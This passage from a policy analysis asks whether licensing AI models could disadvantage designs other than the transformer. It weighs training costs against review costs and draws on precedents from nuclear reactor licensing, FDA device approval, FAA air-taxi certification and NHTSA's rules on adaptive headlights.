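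Guide Labs has avoided this problem because its concept module can sit on top of layers that run well on existing chips. A safer design that reuses most of the transformer is therefore much easier to adopt than one that replaces it, whatever regulators do.

Developers of a new design must also pay for the training run. Training the transformer in the earlier example would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 140 days on 20,000 chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that comes to about $135 million. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million, less than a quarter of that. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in early 2026, enough for several such runs. A famous founder can therefore raise the money without first having a competitive product, but most researchers with an unusual design can't.

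The value of the know-how is harder to estimate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models. Much of their knowledge concerns transformers: how fast to adjust the weights, which faults appear at large scale, and how to rescue a failing run. Thousands of engineers have fixed most of the transformer's inefficiencies since 2017. Gao and colleagues' training method, by contrast, leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and they list several other unfixed inefficiencies. A new design's early results therefore understate what it could do, though nobody can say by how much.

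### Comparing these costs with the cost of review

No government publishes what a review costs the developer of an unfamiliar model, so any comparison needs assumptions. Suppose a transformer costs $135 million to train and a rival design of equal ability would earn $25 million a month. Suppose also that the rival loses three months of sales to a longer review and has to pay $12 million for new tests, as in the earlier example of the three start-ups.

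| Obstacle for the rival design | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times the training compute | $135 billion |
| 100 times the training compute | $13 billion |
| 10 times the training compute | $1.2 billion |
| 1.5 times the training compute | $68 million |
| Three more months in review | $75 million |
| New tests | $12 million |

On these figures, the review costs $87 million, about the same as the extra compute for a design that needs 1.6 times as much as the transformer. A licence would add a negligible amount to the cost of a sparse transformer, and abolishing it would not bring the design to market. But the review could be the largest obstacle for a design that is nearly as efficient as the transformer.

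Whether the review or the compute disadvantage costs more depends on how much the model would earn. If it would earn $250 million a month, a three-month delay costs $750 million, more than even a sixfold disadvantage in compute. Leading companies with large revenues would lose the most money from a delay, but they can keep selling their older models while they wait, whereas a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell.

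Small experiments are in a different position. By the usual formula, Steerling-8B took about

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.35 × 10¹² = 6.5 × 10²² operations,

although the formula is only approximate for a model with an unusual design. That is below even the 10²³ at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At the same rental price, the final training run would have cost roughly $73,000. A compulsory $12 million test would have cost about 160 times as much and would surely have prevented the experiment, so exemptions for small models do a great deal to protect research on safer designs.

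The exemption ends as a design gets close to competing with leading models. To reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, Guide Labs would need about 1,850 times the compute it used for Steerling-8B. Investors would have to commit the money before anyone knew whether concept labels still worked at that size or whether a regulator would accept them as evidence. A licensing rule would be more likely to stop a larger version of Steerling-8B than any other candidate, because Steerling-8B has already overcome some of the obstacles that still hold the others back.

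## How nuclear licensing treated new reactor designs

Several nuclear companies have had a design that looked workable, and perhaps safer than the usual one, but needed approval from a regulator whose rules were written for a different kind of design. Guide Labs might one day be in the same position. The comparison also came up in American politics in June 2026, when the congressman Ro Khanna and Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, exchanged posts about a nuclear-style agency for AI.

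Nearly all American power reactors use one basic design, the light-water reactor. This is a strong precedent for critics of AI licensing if licensing caused it, but a weaker one if the design was already dominant before the detailed rules existed. Even then, the rules may have made the design harder to replace.

### Water, gas, sodium and salt

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry heat away from its uranium fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The water is under high pressure at about 300 °C, so if a large pipe breaks, much of it quickly turns to steam and escapes. The reaction stops, but the fuel at first still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produces at full power, and it can melt unless the plant supplies more cooling.

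A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium as its coolant. Its fuel consists of TRISO particles, which are tiny uranium kernels coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. *Regulatory history of non-light-water reactors in the U.S.* (Samanta, Diamond and Horak, 2020) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed one such design in the 1980s. The reactor's core would heat up slowly if cooling failed, and the particles would hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600 °C. But hot helium could damage metal parts, and air or moisture could reach the hot graphite around the fuel.

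X-energy expects the gas-cooled reactor it is developing, the Xe-100, to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The usual distance for a light-water plant is 16 kilometres. If both zones are circles, the Xe-100's zone covers 1/1,600 of the area.

Liquid sodium and molten salt can carry heat at high temperatures without high pressure, so a broken pipe would not release a burst of steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Sodium-cooled reactors have a mixed record. EBR-II, a test reactor in Idaho, ran for more than 30 years, and in 1986 it shut itself down safely when operators deliberately cut off its normal cooling. Fermi 1, a plant in Michigan, partly melted in 1966 after something blocked the flow of sodium to some of its fuel. The safety claims for these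 designs therefore cover only particular accidents, and each design makes other kinds possible.

### How light water won

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history to illustrate Arthur's theory of lock-in. Cowan argues that light water was probably inferior to other technologies and dominated largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. The second, the Seawolf, had a sodium-cooled reactor that leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one.

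The American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, so it adapted naval technology for the one that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse lost money selling light-water stations at fixed prices, but the deals won customers and gave builders experience. American loans and enriched uranium helped sell the same design in Europe.

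Designs other than light water were available. In July 1957, a sodium-cooled reactor in California became the first in the country to supply the commercial grid, according to an NRC chronology. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at first. Britain and France tried for 15 years to make them the world's standard, but sold the last one in 1967. By the end of 1975, light water completely dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design survived as a possible competitor, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

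Most of the detailed American rules came after the Navy, the subsidies and the loss-making sales had established water-cooled reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued the basic licensing regulation, Part 50, in 1956, but it did not add general design criteria for water-cooled plants until 1971 or a detailed rule on emergency cooling until 1974. American rules also cannot explain why Britain and France failed to sell gas-cooled reactors elsewhere.

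The blog Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that inertia around light-water reactors, some of it regulatory, blocked solutions that were "both safer and more economical". The evidence doesn't support that claim in full, because nobody built enough of the alternatives to learn their cost. Customers also resisted new designs. In a survey described in *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development*, American utility executives rejected all radical departures from proven technology. They also asked for more predictable licensing, so worry about regulators may have been one reason they preferred proven designs.

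### What the rules required of everyone else

Under Part 50, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Part 52, which dates from 1989, allows a single combined licence and lets a company have a design certified before anyone orders it. Both are largely tailored to large light-water plants, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In a 2012 report to Congress, quoted in the NRC's *Part 53*, the regulator said that its safety philosophy applied to every reactor but that the "specific and prescriptive aspects" of its rules clearly focused on the existing light-water fleet.

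An applicant with a different design had to go through these rules one by one. For rules that applied only to light-water reactors, it had to propose suitable substitutes. Other rules applied to every power reactor but made sense only for water-cooled ones, and the applicant had to request exemptions from those. The NRC can grant an exemption if the law allows it, the public faces no undue risk, and there are special circumstances, such as when applying the rule would not serve its purpose.

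A light-water plant normally has a thick, nearly leak-tight containment building around the reactor to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The Xe-100 relies instead on what the NRC calls functional containment, in which coatings on the fuel particles and several other barriers together hold in the material. If the rule requires a building, the developer must either pay for one it considers unnecessary or persuade the regulator that these barriers are good enough. Similarly, the start-up that uses labelled concepts in place of visible reasoning would have to either add visible reasoning it considers unnecessary or persuade the regulator that labelled concepts are good enough.

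The NRC was willing to consider such arguments. It reviewed PRISM, a sodium-cooled design, between 1986 and 1994 and found eight departures from its light-water guidance. Samanta and colleagues report that all but one, which concerned the control room, were eligible for approval. After the designers made changes, NRC staff saw "no obvious impediments" to a licence. But the eight-year review provided only advice before any formal application, and nobody ordered a PRISM.

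Exemptions are a poor measure of the disadvantage new designs face, because some have nothing to do with the reactor. For example, in May 2025 the NRC exempted TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming, from the agency's definition of construction so that the company could work on the non-nuclear part of the site during the review.

### Fort St. Vrain and the other exceptions

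People sometimes say that the United States has only ever licensed light-water reactors. *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* (2026), by the investment firm Nucleation Capital, makes the narrower claim that the NRC had licensed only light-water reactors until 2019.

The broad claim is false, because the Atomic Energy Commission licensed Fermi 1 and two gas-cooled plants: Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, which ran from 1966 to 1974, and Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. The narrow claim is nearly right for power stations, because the NRC opened only in 1975 and inherited Fort St. Vrain's licence, though it regulated the plant throughout its commercial life, from 1979 to 1989. The NRC also came close to approving a sodium-cooled plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. Its licensing board resolved every issue about the construction permit in January 1984, but the project had already lost its funding. Samanta and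 colleagues also count 12 licensed reactors with liquid fuel in the NRC's early days, although the largest produced only 50 kilowatts of heat.

Fort St. Vrain is the most useful of these cases because its regulators were lenient. They gave it a research and development licence, for which the law called for the minimum necessary regulation. Moses, who worked on the plant's regulation in the 1980s, recalls in *Lessons Learned from Supporting NRC Licensing and Regulatory Activities* (2006) that the original officials thought they could shut it down at once if it had a real safety problem. The plant still failed, for reasons that had little to do with regulatory paperwork. Water from the bearings of its helium circulators kept leaking into the reactor. Two control rods once failed to drop when they should have, and six failed on another occasion. Water had also made the balls in the backup shutdown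 system stick together. The plant produced only an eighth of the electricity its designers had intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Lemon’ of A-Plants Near Denver Closed Voluntarily* (1989), and it closed for good after cracks appeared in its steam generators.

The leniency also unexpectedly harmed later gas-cooled designs. It was partly meant to let the plant's designer, General Atomics, gather data for them, but nobody made the company document its results properly. When the NRC assessed the next gas-cooled design in the late 1980s, it found a "paucity of relevant experimental data". Ten years of commercial operation had contributed little to the case for a second plant. An AI regulator that exempted small experimental models and kept no record of how they behaved could similarly lack data when a developer applied to release a large one.

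Licensing may still have discouraged other gas-cooled plants. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that utilities cancelled ten more of them while Fort St. Vrain was struggling. It also mentioned strict new federal rules and a collapse in the nuclear industry. Utilities cancelled many light-water plants in those years too, so the cancellations do not show that the rules were harder on gas-cooled ones.

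### How long recent reviews took

Four recent approvals give some idea of how the old rules work in practice. All four companies spent years in talks with NRC staff before they applied.

| Design | Coolant | Approval | Time from application |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 50 megawatts | Light water | Design certification, January 2023 | About 6 years |
| Kairos Hermes | Molten salt | Construction permit, December 2023 | About 2 years |
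| TerraPower Natrium | Sodium | Construction permit, early 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| X-energy Xe-100 | Helium | Construction permit, November 2026 | About 19 months |

NuScale's light-water design took the longest to license, but it was also the most complete. NuScale wanted a certificate that any future customer could use, whereas a construction permit lets a company settle many details later. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, a figure that includes much of the engineering. When it enlarged the reactor to 77 megawatts, it needed another approval and received it in May 2025, according to SMR Intel's *SMR NRC Approval Tracker*.

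The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* lists four recent permits for designs that do not use light water, including one for Hermes. Hermes is a small test reactor, so TerraPower's plant is a better guide to commercial projects. NRC staff finished their technical review of the plant in less than 18 months, according to the American Public Power Association, and 11 per cent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. But TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* reports that the company worked with the regulator's staff for more than four years in all.

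The gap between formal review time and total time is wider for X-energy. The NRC scheduled 18 months for its review, half the 36 months it says a typical construction permit takes, according to Utility Dive. But X-energy had been talking to the NRC since 2018, so the formal review was about a fifth of the eight years between first contact and permit. Regulation doesn't account for all of that time, since the company was also designing its reactor. Even so, an AI regulator that published only its formal review times would leave out most of what a new design has to go through. X-energy still needs a licence to operate the plant, and its customer, the chemical company Dow, has not decided whether to build it.

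These cases make it hard to argue that the old rules blocked new designs outright. They are weaker evidence about earlier decades, because Congress and the president had been pressing the NRC to go faster, and X-energy's chief executive gave reforms by Congress part of the credit. Oklo, a start-up with a very small reactor that also did not use light water, applied in 2020, but the NRC refused the application in 2022 because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The NRC did not find the reactor unsafe. This is the kind of refusal Huber described, although Oklo could have avoided it with a fuller application. A post on X-energy's blog, *Solving for What's Next*, calls it misleading to blame slow licensing entirely on the NRC. X-energy has an interest in staying on good terms with its regulator, but the post's advice that failed applicants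 look first at their own application fits Oklo's case.

### What Part 53 changed

In 2019 Congress passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which required the NRC to write rules that would work for any kind of reactor. The NRC had raised the idea publicly in 2006. Its staff published draft passages from 2020 onwards, and by 2022 they had two versions. Framework A relied heavily on calculations of risk, while Framework B was closer to the traditional rules. In 2023 the staff sent the commissioners a combined draft of more than 1,000 pages. In 2024 the commissioners dropped Framework B and told staff to revise the rest, and the NRC published the result for comment that October.

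The NRC approved the final rule, known as Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The NRC (2026) called it the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956. It came almost two years before Congress's deadline, but 20 years after the NRC first raised the idea.

Part 53 sets the level of safety applicants must achieve and lets them propose features that achieve it. It drops or generalizes several familiar requirements.

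| Subject | Usual light-water approach | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Safety functions must survive the failure of any single component | An assessment of the whole plant's risk, with several layers of protection and monitoring |
| Containment | A nearly leak-tight structure | Any barrier or set of barriers that effectively limits the escape of radioactive material |
| Operators | Licensed staff on site | Staffing to suit the design, with some work possible from elsewhere |
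| Location | Preferably where few people live | Denser areas allowed after weighing risks to society against benefits |
| Aircraft impact | A separate assessment | Part of the general assessment of hazards |

The central tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which follows each accident through its stages and multiplies the chances. Suppose normal cooling fails once in 100 years, the backup then fails one time in 1,000, and the fuel overheats in one of every 100 such cases. The yearly chance of overheated fuel is

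0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

The calculation is the same whether the coolant is water, helium or sodium, but the figures that go into it depend on the design. Moses gives two examples of engineers borrowing figures from the wrong design. General Atomics expected its reactors to keep running through most losses of outside power because British gas-cooled stations had done so. But those stations had several small turbines, while Fort St. Vrain had a single large one that struggled even with a reduction in power. General Atomics also took the accepted chance that a light-water pressure vessel will burst, one in 10 million a year, and applied it to the large closures in Fort St. Vrain's concrete vessel. That figure depended on regular inspections, which the closures never had. A neutral method can therefore give a misleading answer about a new design, as the biology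 quiz might about a latent reasoner.

Part 53 allows for this to some extent by letting applicants use other systematic ways of evaluating risk, alone or with probabilistic assessment. But according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, guidance on these alternatives was still in draft, and NRC staff would find applications based on probabilistic assessment easier to review.

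Nucleation Capital (2026) reports an NRC official's estimate that Part 53 could bring approvals in 18 months or less and cut the cost of an application by half or more. The firm also cites a 2023 analysis of an earlier draft, which put the net saving to industry and regulator at $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. This is the best available estimate of the cost of the mismatch between old rules and new designs, though it is a forecast and covers more than exemptions. TerraPower's plant is likely to cost around $4 billion, so the saving would be less than 2 per cent of the total. It would matter more to a start-up than that percentage suggests, because a start-up pays for licensing years before it can sell electricity.

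#### An optional route with few known users

Part 53 is optional. Parts 50 and 52 remain in force, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), so a company that has prepared for the old rules can still use them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* considers the light-water rules a persistent source of delay and says the next test is whether developers choose the new rules.

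TerraPower and X-energy, the best-known applicants so far, used Part 50, but both applied before Part 53 was final, so their choice is weak evidence against Part 53. X-energy also had a reason to like the old route. An executive told Canary Media (2026) that "Part 50 is a great process for new designs" because a company can change the design while building it. X-energy had sent the NRC more than two dozen reports before applying, and the regulator had approved nearly all its methods. A company that knows how to get an unusual reactor approved under the old rules has less need of new ones. Even if a review takes only the 18 months the official estimated, an application filed on the day Part 53 took effect might not get an answer until October 2027.

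The older route is changing too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further, 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Another new NRC rule lets applicants under Part 50 or Part 53 directly use safety reviews that the energy or defence departments have already done on demonstration reactors. A new design can therefore build a track record before it reaches the commercial regulator. Fort St. Vrain was supposed to provide such a record but did not.

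### How far the comparison with AI goes

Officials wrote the nuclear rules around the dominant reactor design, which made developers of other designs do extra work for decades, even though nobody had set out to exclude them and the regulator knew about the problem. This supports the critics on an important point. However, the NRC approved sodium, salt and helium designs under the old rules once companies had the money, evidence and patience to seek approval, which supports the defenders.

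It is much less clear that an AI agency could write its own Part 53. That rule works because every reactor can cause the same main harm, a release of radiation, which engineers can express as a dose to a person at a given distance. They can calculate how much heat the fuel will give off after shutdown and test TRISO particles in a furnace to see when they start to leak. There is no common unit for AI harms such as data theft, help with a weapon and loss of control, and nobody can calculate from a model's architecture what it will do after training. A rule requiring AI developers to keep total risk below a set figure would not favor any design, but neither the developer nor the examiner would know how to calculate that risk.

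The NRC must decide whether a company may build a reactor before there is a reactor to test, so it relies on drawings, calculations and experience with similar plants. An AI regulator can run the finished model thousands of times in a day before its public release. A new AI design should therefore need less of a track record than a new reactor does for harms that show up in tests.

The two industries differ most in their timescales. The NRC presented an 18-month review as a success. For a plant that Dow would expect to use for 60 years, a delay of that length lowers the present value of the income by about a tenth, at an interest rate of 7 per cent. An AI model could be out of date before such a review ended. Slow rule changes would also matter more for AI. The NRC took seven years to carry out Congress's 2019 order, and when it finished, the companies that had wanted new rules still wanted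 to build much the same kinds of reactor. AI models changed far more over the same period, since OpenAI's best language model in 2019 was GPT-2.

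## How certification treated new aircraft, medical devices and headlights

Medical devices go out of date far sooner than reactors, so they are a closer match for AI models. Medtronic, the world's largest device company, earned 38 per cent of its 2013 revenue from products it had introduced in the previous three years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also approved enough new kinds of device for an economist to measure how long approval took. The evidence from aircraft and headlights consists of individual cases, but in the headlight case a rule helped keep a probably safer design off American roads for about 16 years.

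### Devices with and without a predecessor

The FDA has regulated devices since 1976 and sorts them by risk, from tongue depressors (low) through hearing aids (moderate) to pacemakers (high). Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company names a device already on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that its own device has the same purpose and is at least about as safe and effective. The new device may use different technology only if this raises no new kind of safety question. The maker of a new blood-pressure cuff can usually compare it with an older cuff and skip the clinical trial.

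The law automatically puts a new kind of device in the high-risk class, however harmless it is, because it has no predicate. Its maker can apply for premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from a clinical trial. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the device and moves it to a lower class. Other companies can then name that device as their predicate. Congress created De Novo in 1997, but until 2012 a company first had to file a 510(k) application and wait for the FDA to reject it.

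The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application in 90 days, a De Novo request in 150, and a premarket approval in 180, or 320 if it consults an advisory committee. These targets exclude time spent waiting for the company. Gathering the evidence usually takes longer than the review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that the FDA approved under priority review between 2006 and 2013, and found that the main clinical trial lasted a median of three years.

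### How long the first of a kind waits

The economist Ariel Stern reports in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34 per cent longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), has the same main result and describes the data and method in detail.

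The data cover 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gives each device a product code, such as the one for silicone breast implants, and these devices had 249 codes. Stern compared the pioneer, the first device in each code, with the follower, the first device whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer. Both needed premarket approval, so the follower did not have an easier route. Stern also adjusted for the company, its experience with the FDA, the medical speciality, the year and any priority review.

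Only the first device in a code faced a clear delay. When Stern excluded these first devices, the order in which the others arrived made no clear difference to their review times. Drugs showed the opposite pattern, as each successive drug of a type took about 2 per cent longer. Stern points out that companies test nearly all drugs in the same sequence of trials, whereas a heart valve and a breast implant need very different evidence, and the FDA often hasn't decided what evidence to require when it receives the first application.

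A pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so the delay equalled about 16 per cent of that period. Stern estimates that the delay cost a typical device about 8 per cent of its lifetime revenue. The same delay would take up 60 per cent of the selling time of an AI model that went out of date after 12 months. The delay may also have influenced which companies tried to be first. Among makers of heart and circulatory devices, financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52 per cent smaller share of pioneers than of followers.

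#### Unfamiliar technology or unclear instructions

Reviewers might be slow because they do not understand a new device, or because nobody has settled what the application should contain. Stern tried to separate these explanations by studying 183 heart and circulatory devices in eight families, such as stents and pacemakers. One family is implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. When some makers began using two electrodes, the FDA gave their devices a new product code, although its reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked.

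The first device in a new code still took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, even after Stern allowed for whether it was also the first in its family. Being first in the family made no clear difference, and Stern concluded that technological novelty was largely unrelated to review time. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The eight families included very few truly new technologies, and the margin of error for the effect of being first in a family runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower.

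Stern then looked at four documents, published between 2008 and 2010, in which the FDA described what it wanted in applications for nine product codes.

| Device | Average review before guidance | Average review after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents in blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Catheters for destroying faulty heart tissue | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

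Stern estimates the overall reduction at about 6.1 months, or 40 per cent. Only 15 of the 64 approvals came after the guidance, and by then reviewers had more experience with the devices. The data may also leave out some slow reviews that the FDA had not finished. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 to avoid that problem, but the guidance came out later.

Guidance also tends to arrive too late to help the first applicant. The first maker of a drug-eluting stent, a tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine, applied for FDA approval in 2002, but the agency did not publish its criteria until 2008, after it had approved four such stents. For AI licensing, the study suggests that examiners' inexperience with a new architecture may matter less than their failure to tell applicants what to submit, which makes the secrecy of the American review framework more worrying.

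Stern's data include only devices that the FDA approved. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought it was close to approval in 2002. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. If a company runs out of money during such a trial, its device never enters the data, so the study may understate the harm to pioneers.

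### Whether comparison with old devices protects patients

The 510(k) route resembles the reference-model clause in the EU's Code of Practice. A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can lead back to a device sold before 1976 that the FDA never tested. If each device is 2 per cent weaker than the one before, which a test might easily miss, the device ten steps later is 18 per cent weaker than the original. The EU clause limits such chains because a reference model must have had a full assessment or predate the Code.

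DePuy's ASR hip replacement, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, came from a chain of this kind. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced it back through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably establish safety and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

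Recall figures are harder to interpret. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could cause death or serious injury. Eighty of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. But 510(k) devices are far more numerous, and Stern reports that high-risk devices make up about 1 per cent of those the FDA regulates each year. Almost a fifth of the recalls is a large share for such a small group, but one would expect that of devices that keep people alive. We can't tell from these counts which route protects patients better.

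Changes in the rules provide better evidence. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of device but not others. Companies, especially small ones and those with little regulatory experience, then produced more and better new technology in the affected types. More firms entered the market and prices fell. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers argued that deregulation could also improve safety. However, the FDA chose types it already knew well, so the result is weak evidence about relaxing the rules for an unfamiliar one.

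Testing can also be worth the delay. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in Europe with those in the United States, where testing requirements were stricter and devices arrived later. They found patterns consistent with doctors learning valuable information from the extra American tests. On this evidence, comparison with an older device is a reasonable shortcut for well-understood products, as long as someone occasionally tests the newest device from scratch.

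### Special conditions and electric air taxis

To approve an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agrees with the manufacturer on a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer does the analysis and tests, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the agency issues a type certificate if the design meets the requirements.

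When a design has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to achieve the same level of safety as those rules. The manufacturer can then use the feature without waiting for a general change in the law. The FAA used special conditions in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, but they could not make up for a poor estimate of how the batteries would fail. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed nine days apart, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for about three months.

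They are also a slow way to approve a design in which almost everything is new. Part 23, the American rules for small aeroplanes, used to sort aircraft by weight and engine type and prescribe many details for each. Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013, and the FAA replaced the details with requirements for results. The new version dates from 2016 and took effect in 2017 (Avionics International, 2022). A manufacturer can now propose its own way to meet a requirement, or follow an industry standard that the FAA has accepted.

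Electric air taxis were an early test of the new rules. They take off vertically like a helicopter, then fly forward on wings. The California company Joby applied in 2018 to certify one that carries a pilot and four passengers. In May 2020 it became the first air taxi company to sign a certification basis under Part 23, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment*.

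#### The change of route in 2022

Two years later the FAA decided to treat air taxis as powered-lift aircraft instead of aeroplanes. That category had existed since 1997 without airworthiness standards or operating rules of its own, as FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance* explains. According to Vertical's *The FAA makes a U-turn on its approach to powered-lift*, the change moved air taxis from Section 21.17(a) to Section 21.17(b). Section 21.17(a) covers aircraft for which standards already exist, with special conditions where necessary, while under Section 21.17(b) the FAA puts together requirements for each design.

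The main difficulty was pilot training. Regulators had to decide what training a person needs to fly an aircraft that switches between helicopter and aeroplane modes, and a government audit had warned of "new and complex safety challenges", according to AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria*. The Vertical Flight Society's *FAA Changes Course on eVTOL Certification* reports that the head of the FAA had publicly backed the Part 23 plan only months before the agency's flight standards office began to review it.

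The new requirements for Joby's design still came largely from Part 23, so the performance-based rules worked for the aircraft itself. They did not solve the problem of separate pilot and operator rules that depended on the kind of aircraft. An AI law could have the same weakness if its tests suited every architecture but another law, such as one on liability or government purchasing, applied only to language models.

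The FAA said the change would not delay certification, according to FLYING's *FAA ‘Modifying’ Approach to eVTOL Certification*. Joby signed a revised certification basis in July 2022, 26 months after the first. That November, the FAA proposed detailed criteria in its *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2022), and in 2024 it issued final criteria for a design by Joby's rival Archer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) reported that the FAA also chose to write temporary operating rules, so that companies could start flying while it gathered data for permanent ones. The temporary rules came out in October 2024.

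In 2022 Joby hoped for approval by the end of 2024. In July 2026 it still had "a finite amount of work" to do before the flight tests that count towards certification could begin, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. That November Joby and Archer both postponed their first American passenger flights until 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Neither company has a type certificate. Joby applied for one eight years ago and has announced no date for receiving it.

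The change of route probably explains only part of the delay. In November 2026 Archer had not yet completed a piloted flight in which its aircraft went from vertical to forward flight, and no regulator could certify the aircraft before it had made one. The companies' original dates may also have been too optimistic. China's regulator gave EHang a type certificate for a passenger-carrying electric aircraft in October 2023, but that aircraft has neither wings nor a pilot, so it avoids two of the hardest problems.

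### How a standard kept adaptive headlights off American roads

American carmakers can sell a new model without a licence. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and must recall it if it does not. In Europe, officials must approve production samples before a new model goes on sale. Despite this extra step, adaptive headlights reached European drivers before American ones.

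An ordinary car has a low beam, which avoids dazzling other drivers, and a high beam, which lights the road much further ahead. An adaptive headlight uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the beam that would reach them. The driver still gets something close to a high beam everywhere else, including the roadside, where a pedestrian might be walking. Europe first allowed adaptive headlights in 2006.

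The American standard, No. 108, required a low beam and a high beam and set minimum and maximum amounts of light in particular directions for each. An adaptive beam is partly low and partly high. The standard did not mention such beams, and SAE, an engineering society, wrote in 2016 that it was unclear how the standard would treat them. Some carmakers argued that they counted as supplemental lighting, which the standard permits if it does not interfere with the required lamps. A company that wrongly relied on this argument might have had to recall every car.

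In March 2013, Toyota asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to change the standard. The agency did not publish a proposal until October 2018, when it said for the first time that the existing wording probably did not allow adaptive beams. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in February 2022 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022).

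In the meantime, NHTSA could grant a temporary exemption for a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard required, which is a kind of equivalence clause. Volkswagen applied for one in 2016 and BMW in 2017, each for a limited number of cars. NHTSA did not decide either request until the day it published the new rule, when it denied both, giving the new rule as its reason.

#### Writing a test for a beam that changes

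Part of the delay arose because regulators needed a new test. The old tests measured one lamp at a time in a laboratory and could not show whether a moving car would dim the right part of its beam. In Europe, an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether its lights dazzle anyone. That method works for almost any design, but American law requires objective criteria, so NHTSA had to develop a track test with light meters.

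The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that running every scenario in the agency's proposal with each type of vehicle would take 272 tests, and Toyota counted 10,000 possible combinations. The final rule has eight scenarios and lets testers replace the other moving vehicles with fixed stands fitted with car lamps.

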